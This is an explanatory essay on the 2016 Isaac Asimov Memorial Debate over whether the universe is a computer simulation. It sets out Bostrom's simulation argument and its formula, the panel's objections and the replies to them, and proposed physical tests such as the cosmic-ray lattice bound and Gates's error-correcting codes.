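# The 2016 Asimov Memorial Debate on whether the universe is a simulation

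## What was the 2016 debate, and what argument was it about?

The 2016 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate was a public panel on whether the universe is a computer simulation. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, director of the Hayden Planetarium at the American Museum of Natural History in New York, hosted it at the museum on 5 April 2016. It was the seventeenth in a yearly series in memory of Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction and popular-science writer, who did much of the research for his books in the museum's halls and libraries. His widow, Janet Asimov, and his friends endowed the series. According to the transcript, the American Museum of Natural History's *2016 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2016), tickets sold out in three minutes. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2016) mocked the topic in *Local Debates*, a blog post from the day before the event, writing that a few days earlier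 he would have been sure it was a joke.

Tyson told the audience that he was using the word "debate" loosely and that they should think of themselves as eavesdropping on scientists in a breakout room at a conference.

Tyson had chosen the subject partly because of James Gates, a theoretical physicist at the University of Maryland. In the American Museum of Natural History's *2011 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2011), Gates had told him that his equations contained computer codes of the kind that web browsers use, and that this made him wonder whether he lived in the Matrix, the simulated world of the film. In 2016, Tyson remembered this as a suggestion that somebody had programmed us. Gates immediately replied that he was not sure of that.

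Zohreh Davoudi, a nuclear physicist at MIT, simulates the force that binds quarks together. She and two colleagues had proposed where signs of a simulated universe might show up. Max Tegmark, an MIT cosmologist, had written a book on the universe as mathematics, and thought a character in a computer game would find rigid mathematical rules in its world, as physicists do in ours. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, saw the question as a modern form of the old worry that an evil genius might be deceiving us about everything. Lisa Randall, a particle physicist at Harvard, was chosen as the sceptic. Tyson told her he had wanted to anchor the panel in "somebody who I knew was not going there".

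### Bostrom's argument

Before the event the museum put out a reading list, the American Museum of Natural History's *The Very Real Questions About a Simulated Universe*. At its head stood a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilization at our level of development ever reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it has most of the technology that physical law allows.
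2. Almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor simulations, that is, simulations of the whole mental history of a people like its own forebears.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

This three-way claim is the conclusion of the simulation argument. The simulation hypothesis, that we live in a computer simulation someone created, corresponds only to the third proposition.

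Bostrom's argument takes as given a premise from the philosophy of mind called substrate independence. It holds that consciousness does not require neurons, so a computer running the right processes would be conscious as a brain is. Bostrom assumed a fairly weak version, in which copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses, would be sufficient for consciousness. He did not assume that a program that talks and acts like a human must have experiences. Neurotransmitters and growth factors affect how people think and feel, but on this view they do so only by changing what the brain computes, so a simulation can leave out any chemical details that don't affect the computation.

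If this premise were false, the argument would fail no matter how good the engineering was. Chalmers said on stage that if consciousness requires a specific biology, a simulation of the entire universe would contain only unfeeling "zombies". Anyone who was conscious could then conclude that they were not in a simulation of this kind.

The next step is an estimate of cost. Bostrom had two figures for the human brain. Scaling up from a piece of nervous tissue that engineers had already replicated, the contrast-enhancing circuitry of the retina, gives about 10^14 operations per second. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10^16 to 10^17. He then took 100 billion humans, living 50 years each at 30 million seconds a year, and arrived at 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the mental history of humankind. (Multiplied out, his own inputs come to about ten times that. The slip is harmless, since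 he allowed for an error of several orders of magnitude.)

He compared this with the power of a computer with the mass of a large planet, built on known design principles, which he roughly estimated at 10^42 operations per second. By his numbers, such a machine could simulate every human thought and sensation there has ever been in one second, using less than a millionth of its capacity. A posthuman civilization might own a great many of these machines.

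The estimate deliberately covers very little besides brains. Bostrom thought it obviously infeasible to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. A simulator needs only to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything irregular. It can leave out the inside of the Earth, give distant stars only the few properties that people can observe, and generate the view through an electron microscope when somebody looks. Computers are an exception, because people build them out of unobserved microscopic parts and then check the results, so the simulation might have to model them at the level of individual logic elements. If the inhabitants still noticed an error, the simulators could edit their memories, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. In an updated defence, *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) compared simulating only what people observe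 with computer games that generate the landscape only where the player goes.

### The formula

The core of the argument is a piece of counting, and it needs four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level technological civilizations that survive to a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the share of those posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations. A civilization also counts if only a few of its members want to, provided they can afford it.
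- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

Suppose that on average H people live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. Those H people are unsimulated. Each ancestor simulation adds another H people, and the average number of such simulations per civilization, counting the many civilizations that run none, is f_P × f_I × N_I. Dividing the simulated people by everybody, H cancels out and leaves

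f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

As an invented example, if one civilization in ten becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.1), one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor simulations (f_I = 0.01), and each of these runs a million (N_I = 1,000,000), the product is 1,000. There are then a thousand simulated people for every unsimulated one, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, even though only one civilization in a thousand runs any simulations.

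If only one posthuman civilization in a hundred million were interested in running ancestor simulations (f_I = 0.00000001) and the other values stayed the same, the product would fall to 0.001 and f_sim to about 0.1%, meaning that almost no one would be simulated.

A million simulations is a low figure, however. On Bostrom's estimates, a single planetary computer could run that many in seconds. If N_I is 10^15, even one interested civilization in a hundred million brings f_sim back up to 99.9999%. Because N_I is enormous, f_sim can stay well below 1 only if f_P or f_I is very close to zero, which gives the three propositions.

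The formula contained a mistake that went unnoticed for years. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) pointed out that H cancels only if the civilizations that simulate their ancestors had, on average, about as many ancestors as the rest had people. Imagine two civilizations. One becomes posthuman after 100 billion lives and runs a thousand ancestor simulations. The other never becomes posthuman but lasts so long that a million times as many people live in it. The formula puts f_sim at 99.8%, but counting the people directly gives about 0.1%, and none of the three propositions is true in this case.

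Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two repairs. The first is to assume that the two populations do not differ by an astronomical factor. They showed that a limit of a million is enough when N_I is very large. Exceeding that limit would take something like 20 billion people alive at a time for 100 million years, without reaching the posthuman stage. The second is to compare only people at the same point in history, ranking everyone by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. Only one person in any history can be number one billion, so a very long history has no more such people than a short one. Either repair restores the three-way conclusion, and the first seems a modest assumption.

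### From a fraction to a degree of belief

To get from the fraction of observers who are simulated to the credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability, that any one observer should have, Bostrom added what he called a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about which kind you are, your credence that you live in a simulation should be x.

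Bostrom illustrated the principle with an example from genetics. Suppose that x% of the population carries a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, and that the sequence has no noticeable effect and correlates with no visible trait. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, you should be x% confident that you carry it. This holds even though the carriers all have different minds and lives from yours, as long as nothing in those lives is linked to the sequence. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to simulated and unsimulated people. He added that if everyone bet according to the principle in a world where nearly all people are simulated, nearly everyone would win.

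The principle applies only when you cannot tell which observer you are. It does not require equal credence in rival theories whenever evidence is short, so it does not determine how to divide belief among the three propositions. Bostrom separately suggested dividing it roughly evenly because we know so little.

### What the argument leaves open

Accepting either of the first two propositions avoids the conclusion that we are almost certainly living in a simulation, but each has a drawback. The first does not necessarily mean that humans will die out soon. Humanity might stay near its current level of technology for ages, or its technology might collapse and never recover. Bostrom thought the most natural reading was extinction through some powerful and dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanobots.

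The second proposition holds only if posthuman civilizations are remarkably alike. A shared moral objection to creating beings who suffer would not be enough, since each civilization would also have to enforce the ban on every individual with the resources to break it. Posthumans might also lose the desire to simulate their ancestors. They may have nothing to learn from it, and if they want amusement, stimulating the brain's reward centres directly would take fewer resources.

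Bostrom has said that one can accept the simulation argument and reject the simulation hypothesis. He gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but generally declines to name a number. He has also noticed that people who hear the argument often accept it and find it obvious which of the three propositions is true, but they disagree about which one.

In New York, Tegmark gave the audience a shorter version of the argument before criticizing it. He said that physics seems to permit computers able to simulate minds that would feel just like ours. He then attributed to Bostrom the claims that, unless we wipe ourselves out, it is overwhelmingly likely that the vast majority of future minds will be inside such computers, and that "if almost all minds are simulated, we're probably simulated".

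The quoted sentence is consistent with Bostrom's argument, since it applies the indifference principle to the third proposition. But Tegmark left out part of the argument in reaching the "if". He kept extinction as a condition mentioned in passing but dropped the possibility that posthumans never run ancestor simulations, which is why Bostrom's conclusion has three parts. Tyson's paraphrase, which Tegmark accepted as fair, partly repaired this omission by supposing that simulating universes "becomes a pastime". However, it also replaced minds with universes, which take far more computation to simulate and which Bostrom never required. *Is the Universe a Simulation?* (Lewin, 2016), a report on the evening for Space.com, also described the argument as being about simulating a universe.

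### Simulated, or only computed

Later in the evening, when Tyson asked about experiments, Chalmers also distinguished the computation hypothesis from the simulation hypothesis. The computation hypothesis is that the universe is fundamentally a computation. The simulation hypothesis adds that someone created the computation for a purpose. Chalmers said the universe could therefore be computational without being a simulation.

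Chalmers had separated the components years before, in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003). He described a "Computational Hypothesis", that bits underlie quarks and electrons as chemistry underlies biology, and a "Creation Hypothesis", that beings outside physical space-time created it and everything in it. Either could be true without the other. The computer scientists Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram have proposed that the universe is some sort of computer, an idea that doesn't require a creator. A believer in God can accept creation without having a view on whether bits underlie physics.

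*The Matrix* is also a slightly misleading guide to Bostrom's scenario. The film's hero has a biological brain that is plugged into a simulated world from outside. Chalmers added a third component to cover such cases, a mind outside the physical world it perceives. Bostrom's simulated people have no body elsewhere and their minds are part of the program, so his scenario, unlike the film's, depends on substrate independence. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a later reply to critics, Chalmers defined the hypothesis broadly enough to cover both scenarios, as the claim that we are living in a lifelong computer simulation.

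On stage, Chalmers drew the distinction in response to Davoudi's proposal to look for signs that space is made of discrete chunks. He liked the idea, but said that a positive result would support only the computation hypothesis and would be neutral on whether anybody had created the universe. Bostrom's reasoning instead arrives at a creator by counting minds, and none of its premises concerns whether space is continuous.

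## Do the panel's objections defeat Bostrom's argument?

Tegmark and Randall both attacked the way Bostrom counts minds, Tegmark immediately after presenting it. The objection Tegmark called a "philosophical nitpick" is the hardest to answer.

### Simulations within simulations

Tegmark objected that Bostrom's argument can be repeated indefinitely. If it convinces you that you are simulated, you can study the physics of your simulated world and find that it allows enormous computers, which will one day contain vast numbers of simulated minds. By the same reasoning, you are then probably a simulation inside a simulation, and applying the argument again puts you another level down. In the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, Tyson compares this to "turtles all the way down", Chalmers jokes that we are at level 42, and Tegmark suspects "something rotten at the core of this argument".

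Bostrom had accepted most of this in 2003. A simulated computer, which programmers call a virtual machine, can run another one, so he thought that reality might have many levels. He wrote that if we ever ran ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we were simulated, and suspect that our simulators were too.

This is odd but not contradictory. A person three levels up is still simulated, so each repetition of the argument adds to the earlier conclusion without cancelling it. Bostrom's fraction f_sim also counts everyone who lives in a simulation, however deep, so the argument doesn't have to be repeated at every level.

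The number of levels is probably limited as well, because every simulated computer ultimately runs on a machine in basement reality, the unsimulated level at the bottom, and a finite machine can support only so many levels. Bostrom thought that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take too much computing power, in which case our simulators would probably shut us down when we were about to become posthuman. In 2025 he added that they could instead stop simulated civilizations from using too much computing power. Most civilizations would then be simulated but never run simulations of their own. Teruji Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* (2024) gives a small example. If people in basement reality run 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs 100 more, and the process stops there, then 99% of all worlds contain no simulations, and Tegmark's next round would be a mistake for the people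 in them.

If basement reality allowed infinite computation, the levels might never end. Bostrom did not rule out a stack with no bottom, and called the status of the claim that there must be a bottom level "somewhat obscure". But each round of the regress relies on a questionable assumption, that the physics people observe inside a simulation is a guide to the world outside it.

### Can we know anything about basement reality?

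Tegmark then said that you have to know the actual laws of physics to work out which kinds of minds are most common. If we are simulated, those are the laws of basement reality, which we have no access to. Later in the evening, Davoudi made the related point that the limits our physics places on computing need not hold in a universe simulating ours.

Bostrom replies by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, basement reality must permit simulations and contain at least one, and he takes the third of his propositions to be true. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computers at face value, and the original reasoning applies. Either way, at least one of the three propositions holds.

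The first case skips a step if the third proposition says that almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. The philosopher Jonathan Birch pointed out in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism* (2012) that I could be simulated even though hardly anyone else is. My simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy just to simulate me. The reply by cases therefore establishes only that either I am simulated or one of Bostrom's three propositions is true.

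Birch argued that this weaker claim no longer settles how confident you should be that you are simulated. In the original argument, if you give a credence of 70% to the first two propositions together, you must give at least 30% to almost everyone being simulated, and so about 30% to being simulated yourself. In the four-way version, the 30% applies only to the claim that if you are not simulated, then almost everyone like you is. Birch adapted Bostrom's genetic example to show the difference. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry a certain DNA sequence, but also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Unless you have a reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to trust the 60%. But such a reason would be evidence about your own case, so you should not then rely on indifference.

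He complained more broadly that Bostrom is sceptical only where it suits the argument. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computation to estimate the power of posthuman computers. But he can apply the indifference principle only if we have no evidence on whether we are simulated, and in that case we can't even count on having physical hands. Yet we seem to know about our hands at least as well as we know about the limits of computation.

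Chalmers answered Tegmark and Birch in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his 2022 book on virtual worlds. He conceded that Tegmark may be right about a first-person version of the argument, in which we expect to create many simulated people and infer that we are probably simulated ourselves. Chalmers prefers an impersonal version, about what human-like beings in general can do. He argued that if our world can support simulations, so can any world in which ours is embedded.

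Birch had already considered this kind of reply. A simulator can make one observer believe that their world allows powerful computers by giving them the appropriate experiences, without building any such virtual computers. A simulated person can therefore safely infer only that somebody managed to run at least one simulation. Chalmers answered that evidence this misleading would itself suggest that we are simulated, since it would most likely arise in a simulation. He still accepted that simulations might take too much computing power, which would block the argument.

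Thomas offers a better solution. He agrees that the usual argument undermines itself, and starts instead by asking what we should expect if we are *not* simulated. Our physics would then be the physics of basement reality, so our evidence about computers would be relevant. He takes the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people that we should expect in that case, counting only people in worlds broadly like 21st-century Earth. He proves that, given a version of the indifference principle and no other relevant evidence, the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio.

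In his example, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us and a 10% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by 100 to 1. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. To see why the odds follow, compare three possibilities:

- We are unsimulated, and simulations of people like us exist. Give this a weight of 1.
- We are unsimulated, and no such simulations exist. This is nine times as likely, so its weight is 9.
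- We are simulated. Where such simulations exist, we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as not, so the weight is 100.

That makes 100 against 10, or odds of ten to one that we are simulated, even though simulations seemed unlikely at the outset.

The result changes a lot depending on whether the 90% assumes that we live in basement reality, as Thomas's does. Someone who is 90% sure outright that no such simulations exist anywhere can't be more than 10% confident of being in one. Thomas's reason is that we can learn about basement reality from ordinary evidence only if we live there. That seems right to me for evidence about computers, but it makes the result depend heavily on the prior credence in being simulated.

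Thomas's proviso about other evidence can also be disputed. We ordinarily claim to know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators could save effort by making a world that only looks this way, so if the universe's real age and emptiness are part of our evidence, they count against our being simulated. Thomas tentatively replies that our evidence may include only how the universe appears. Chalmers supports that view with an example. If you know that nine in ten zoo zebras are holograms, you should be 90% confident that the one you are looking at is a hologram, even if it is real.

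Tegmark's objection therefore succeeds against the short version of the argument that he gave the audience, and it means Bostrom must add a fourth possibility to his three. Thomas's version avoids the objection but relies on a disputed view about evidence.

### Randall on probability

Randall objected that probabilities are useful only when they have a well-defined meaning. She said that, going by probability, she was very likely to be Chinese, because there are many more Chinese people than Americans, but she clearly wasn't.

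The indifference principle doesn't have this consequence, because Randall knows which group she belongs to. If she had lost her memory and knew only that she was either Chinese or American, she could reasonably bet on being Chinese.

Her example works better against the Doomsday argument, a prediction from population counts that humanity will end fairly soon. That argument depends on reasoning as if we were a random sample of everyone who will ever live, even though we know which century we live in. Bostrom stressed that his own principle does not require this. He also asked readers to imagine worlds in which 98%, 99%, 99.9% and finally all people are simulated. In the last world you could be certain that you were simulated, so your confidence should plausibly rise towards certainty as the percentage rises.

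Evidence about our own position could still defeat the principle. Bostrom and Kulczycki imagined learning that every civilization that runs ancestor simulations starts running them within a year of building its first one-megahertz processor, and soon shuts down any simulated civilization that fails to do the same. Since we built such a processor decades ago and have survived without running any ancestor simulations, we would then have good reason to think we are not simulated. They knew of no such evidence.

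Some philosophers reject indifference even where the evidence seems equal. Chalmers discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that his opponents have made ten exact duplicates of him and will torture any duplicate who presses the button. By the indifference principle, he is ten times as likely to be a duplicate as the original, and should hold back. Many philosophers think the original still has reason to believe he is the original. Chalmers relies on a weaker rule, that we should be indifferent unless there is a special reason to favour one possibility.

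Randall's objection about infinity was stronger. If there are infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, you can pair them off one to one, or match a thousand simulated people with each unsimulated person, and have nobody left over. The fraction of people who are simulated is then undefined. Tegmark agreed that infinity ruins probabilities, and called this arguably the biggest embarrassment in fundamental physics and cosmology, but he doubted that anything is really infinite. When Randall suggested that the number of universes might be very large instead, such as 10^500, Tegmark said that probabilities would then be fine.

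Bostrom set infinite worlds aside in 2003 but later proposed using densities to handle them. He would draw a sphere around a point in space-time, find the fraction of observations inside it that are of the relevant kind, and see what value that fraction approaches as the sphere grows without limit. For simulations, he would centre the sphere on the computer in basement reality that ultimately runs ours.

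The fraction may not approach any value. In a universe made of enormous shells, each many times larger than the last and alternately rich and poor in simulations, it would rise and fall forever. Thomas restricts his own argument to finite numbers of people because infinite populations raise "general and serious problems" for reasoning from frequencies. But Bostrom pointed out that cosmology also needs a measure of this sort. In a large enough universe, every possible observation is made somewhere, so no theory can predict what we should see without a way to tell typical observations from rare ones. Randall's objection exposes an unsolved problem that the simulation argument shares with a good deal of modern physics.

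### Why would anyone simulate us?

Randall also found it "audacious and ridiculous" to think that simulators would come up with us. She said people are mostly interested in themselves, and she didn't see why a higher species would bother with humans.

If she is right, almost no posthuman civilization runs ancestor simulations, which is Bostrom's second proposition. Her objection therefore supports one part of his three-way conclusion rather than refuting it. Her remark about self-interest may even count against her, since the subjects of ancestor simulations are the simulators' own forebears.

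Tegmark suggested that the simulators might not care about us at all. They might simulate "a bunch of physics", with humans as a by-product, and Randall allowed that this was possible. The simulators would then need no motive for simulating humans, but they would have to compute the physics from which we emerged, which takes vastly more computation than simulating brains. This also wouldn't be an ancestor simulation, so Bostrom's estimate of how many ancestor simulations there could be doesn't apply to it.

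In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, the philosopher Keith Harris gives posthumans a stronger reason not to run simulations. A civilization that doesn't know whether it is simulated has to worry that running simulations will overload the computers it depends on, or prompt its own simulators to shut it down. Even if its first simulations are harmless, the people inside them may run more, and finite resources must eventually run out. Harris thinks this fear would restrain posthumans more reliably than the dangers of climate change and nuclear weapons have restrained us, because each civilization would have reason to hold back regardless of what the others did.

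This makes the second proposition more credible, but the fear partly undermines itself. If it stopped nearly everyone from running simulations, civilizations could conclude that they were probably unsimulated and had nothing to fear. Harris notes that another philosopher, Preston Greene, had already found this kind of instability in the decision whether to simulate. Simulators could also protect themselves by ending their simulations before the inhabitants ran any of their own. And a few reckless civilizations could still run enough simulations to make up for all the cautious ones that ran none.

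### Occam's razor

When Tyson asked what the point of such thinking was, Chalmers brought up Occam's razor, the principle that we should do without hypotheses we don't need. If science gives us equations that describe the world, it is simpler to stop there than to add a simulator. But he added that if we have very good reason to believe there are many simulations, whether we are in one becomes a statistical question, and he thought the statistics might offset the argument from simplicity.

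Occam's razor is a reason to doubt that large numbers of simulated people exist. Once you accept that they do, it gives you little reason to doubt that you are one of them, because supposing so adds nothing further to the world. A critic who uses the razor against Bostrom therefore has to use it to support one of his first two propositions, under which such simulations are rare or absent.

### A gap in the mathematics

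Nobody on stage mentioned the mistake that Bostrom and Kulczycki had found in the formula. Their first repair assumes that civilizations that don't run ancestor simulations are at most a million times as populous as those that do. An example illustrates their proof that this repair works. Suppose that each simulating civilization runs a trillion ancestor simulations, which on Bostrom's estimates would take one planetary computer less than two weeks, and that no more than 99% of people are simulated. For each simulating civilization, there must then be enough unsimulated people to fill about ten billion civilizations of its size. Since the other civilizations are at most a million times as populous, there must be at least 10,000 of them for each one that simulates.

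The number of those 10,000 civilizations that became posthuman determines which of Bostrom's propositions holds. If at least 100 did, fewer than one posthuman civilization in a hundred runs simulations on this scale, which is his second proposition. If fewer than 100 did, more than 9,900, or about 99% of all civilizations, never reached the posthuman stage, which is his first.

"Almost none" here means less than about one in a hundred, which is much weaker than it may sound. R. Dustin Wehr complained about such vague terms in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, a 2017 draft. He found what he considered serious errors while trying to express both repaired arguments in formal logic, and he concluded that the corrected versions were much less impressive.

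Chalmers points out that the formula also leaves out unsimulated beings who have human-type experiences after the posthuman stage, such as robots, or biological humans whom posthumans settle on other planets to re-enact history. If there were enough of them, most people like us would be unsimulated even if all three of Bostrom's propositions were false. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to assume that simulated people would outnumber them because simulated people would need fewer resources, but this is an extra assumption. He also raises the possibility that we are alone. Bostrom's first two propositions are about the fate or choices of nearly all civilizations, so they are less likely to hold if there are many. If ours is the only civilization, one of the two holds as long as we never run any simulations.

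## Could physics show whether we are simulated, and would it matter?

Bostrom reached his conclusion by counting minds, while Davoudi used her own simulations as a model to ask what a simulated universe would look like to physicists inside it.

### How physicists simulate the strong force

*Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) starts from the way nuclear physicists compute the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Even a tiny volume of space contains infinitely many points, and no computer can store a value for each, so physicists replace space and time with a grid and give the fields values only on it. Quantum theory also allows infinitely many ways for the fields to get from one state to another, and the computer samples a finite number of them. When the paper came out, a typical simulated volume was a few femtometres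 wide, a little larger than a proton, with grid points about a tenth of a femtometre apart.

Halving the grid spacing multiplies the computation by about 64, and doubling the width of the box multiplies it by 32. Beane and colleagues nevertheless extrapolated past progress to boxes the size of a cell and eventually a person. They admitted that nobody yet knew how to put gravity or the weak nuclear force on such a grid. They asked what we might notice if our simulators also had finite computers and used the same method.

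### The cosmic-ray test

In relativity, the relation between a particle's energy and its momentum is the same in every direction. For a massless particle the two are simply equal, in units where the speed of light is 1. On a cubic grid with spacing b, the relation for a massless particle such as a photon becomes

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk_x/2) + sin²(bk_y/2) + sin²(bk_z/2)

where E is the energy and k_x, k_y and k_z are the momentum along the three axes of the grid. If the momentum is small compared with 1/b, each function nearly equals the quantity in its brackets, and the equation reduces to the relativistic one. At high momentum it doesn't. Take a photon with momentum 2/b, which in relativity has energy 2/b. On the grid its energy is 1.53/b if it travels along an axis and 1.68/b if it travels along the cube's long diagonal. At a hundredth of that momentum, the grid changes the energy by only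 about 0.003%.

A test therefore needs the most energetic particles available, which are cosmic rays. They arrive from space with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. A grid would limit their energy to roughly 1/b, where b is the grid spacing. Close to that limit, the rays would arrive unevenly from different directions, and their distribution across the sky would have the symmetry of a cube.

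There is already a known reason for cosmic rays to thin out at very high energies. Protons above a certain energy collide with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang and slow down, an effect called the GZK cut-off after the physicists Greisen, Zatsepin and Kuzmin. Observatories see the numbers fall at about the expected energy. If the grid spacing were larger than about 10^-12 femtometres, the grid would have ended the spectrum sooner, so the spacing can be no larger than that. In energy terms, 1/b must be at least about 10^11 GeV. (The paper puts the cut-off at 6 × 10^20 electronvolts, which must be a slip, since no recorded cosmic ray has had that much energy. The usual figure is about ten times lower, and it fits the paper's rounded bound.)

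This was by far the strongest limit in the paper. Measurements of the muon's magnetism gave a limit of 3.6 × 10^7 GeV, and measurements of the strength of electromagnetism gave 4 × 10^8 GeV. But even the strongest limit allows a grid spacing about 60 million times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary idea of space to fail. If the grid is much finer than that limit, GZK collisions remove the particles that would reveal it. Davoudi told the audience that there was currently no evidence of a simulation and that it would be wrong to focus heavily on the idea.

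### What a grid would prove

Chalmers objected that even a clear sign of a grid would support only the computation hypothesis. Tegmark's example of water helps show why. Two hundred years ago, someone wondering how a simulator might save effort on water could have guessed that water has a smallest unit. The guess would have been correct, and atoms do make tiny particles in water jiggle, but nobody takes atoms as evidence of a simulator.

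A cubic grid would suggest a simulation more strongly than discreteness in general would. Beane and colleagues explain that physicists had taken little interest in a natural grid because it would normally violate relativity even at low energies, unless many quantities happened to have finely tuned values. But a programmer might choose a rigid cubic grid for convenience. Finding one should therefore make a simulator somewhat more probable, though it could not settle whether one exists.

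Finding no pattern would tell us very little. In his FAQ, Bostrom says there is little reason to expect superintelligent simulators to use such a crude technique, and that a uniform grid across the observable universe would be extremely wasteful. He adds that physicists already use improved methods that remove this kind of artifact. Beane and colleagues had conceded that probably only the earliest simulations would lack such improvements. But although most of a grid's subtler effects easily escape experiment, they treated the altered energy–momentum relation as an exception. That makes Bostrom's point about waste the stronger one, since it applies to any grid covering all of space.

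### Gates's error-correcting codes

Gates's evidence came from equations rather than observations. He studies supersymmetry, the proposal that every known kind of particle has a partner of another kind, and he had found error-correcting codes in its mathematics. In the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, he says that he mistakenly attributed the codes to Shannon in 2011 and that they were Hamming's.

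A Hamming code adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can find and repair a mistake. To send the four bits 1011, put them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit string. Then choose the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The result is 0110011. If noise flips the sixth bit, the receiver gets 0110001. The group starting at position 1 still has an even number of 1s, but the groups starting at positions 2 and 4 do not. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the error, so the receiver flips that bit back.

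If you add an eighth bit to make the number of 1s even, every valid string has zero, four or eight 1s. Mathematicians call a code "doubly even" when the number of 1s in every valid string is a multiple of four, and such codes appear in Gates's work. He and his collaborators draw simplified supersymmetric equations as diagrams called adinkras. Points stand for particle fields, and coloured lines stand for the operations that turn one field into another. With eight operations, the largest basic diagram is an eight-dimensional cube with 256 corners, each labelled by a string of eight bits. Merging corners gives a smaller set of equations, but the merger is consistent only if it follows a doubly even code. The eight-bit Hamming code has 16 valid strings, so it merges the corners in groups of 16 and leaves 16 points.

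The codes thus describe which sets of equations are possible. Nothing in the equations sends a message or corrects an error, so they give little reason to infer a programmer. Gates said that people who saw his work assumed he believed in simulations, but that he did not.

Randall argued that any universe that lasts must have some kind of error correction, because otherwise mistakes would spread and destroy it. Gates agreed, and said that genetics and evolution was the only other place in nature where he had found error-correcting codes discussed. Randall's claim about all universes is speculative, but the comparison with living things is useful because cells repair their DNA without anyone having programmed them to.

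Tyson wondered whether Gates was seeing computer codes because he lived in an age of computers. Gates replied that his mathematics would matter to physics only if the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, or some other instrument showed that supersymmetry is real. Otherwise he had written "an interesting mathematical fairytale". As of 2025, searches at the collider had found none of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. Randall had pointed out that failing to find them would not rule out supersymmetry, since they might be too heavy for any machine we can build.

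### The cost of simulating a universe

Randall said that simulating the universe takes the computing power of the universe. Simulators would therefore have to approximate, and hide the approximations from us. She would look for evidence of a simulation in places where the approximations fail. Quantum entanglement, for example, links the states of distant particles, and it might break down because the computer could no longer keep track of it. Davoudi listed physical limits on what we could compute ourselves. Energy and the uncertainty principle limit a computer's speed, thermodynamics limits its memory, and the expansion of space puts some regions permanently out of reach.

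Tegmark noted that a simulator with finite resources would have to make our universe finite or let it repeat. The repetition reminded Tyson of the looping backgrounds in *The Flintstones*. Chalmers suggested a "just-in-time" simulation. It might have begun with only his surroundings in Australia and added New York when he moved there, or begun with the Earth and added Pluto when a spacecraft arrived.

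In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza combined two results from physics to calculate what simulators would need if they took fewer shortcuts. Under the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits how much information it can contain. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, equal to kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the computer and k is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza assumed a computer as cold as deep space, which favors the simulators by lowering this minimum.

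| Simulation | Smallest detail | Information | Minimum energy to encode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | Planck length, 1.6 × 10^-33 cm | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 3 × 10^30 times the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth | Planck length | 9.8 × 10^74 bits | Roughly the mass-energy of a globular star cluster |
| Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10^-21 cm | 1.65 × 10^51 bits | The Sun's output over two minutes |

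He chose the low resolution to match observations of neutrinos, particles that can pass through the entire planet before a detector catches them. A coarser simulation could not carry the most energetic ones. An advanced civilization might afford the energy to set up this version, but running it is another matter. Each step can last only as long as light takes to cross the smallest detail, so one simulated second takes more than 10^31 steps. Vazza's best possible computer, a microscopic black hole, would need between about 1.4 million and 100 million years for that second. (He gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his own number of seconds comes to a tenth of that.)

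The inhabitants would not notice the delay, because their thoughts and clocks would slow down with everything else. But even at the faster rate, the simulators would wait about 4 × 10^15 years for one century of history, or roughly 300,000 times the age of the universe.

Bostrom replied that critics who assume a comprehensive simulation "miss the point". Vazza's simulators update every part of the planet at every step, including the interior, while Bostrom's would leave the interior out. Bostrom added that even if comprehensive simulations were possible, we would be unlikely to live in one, because the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones.

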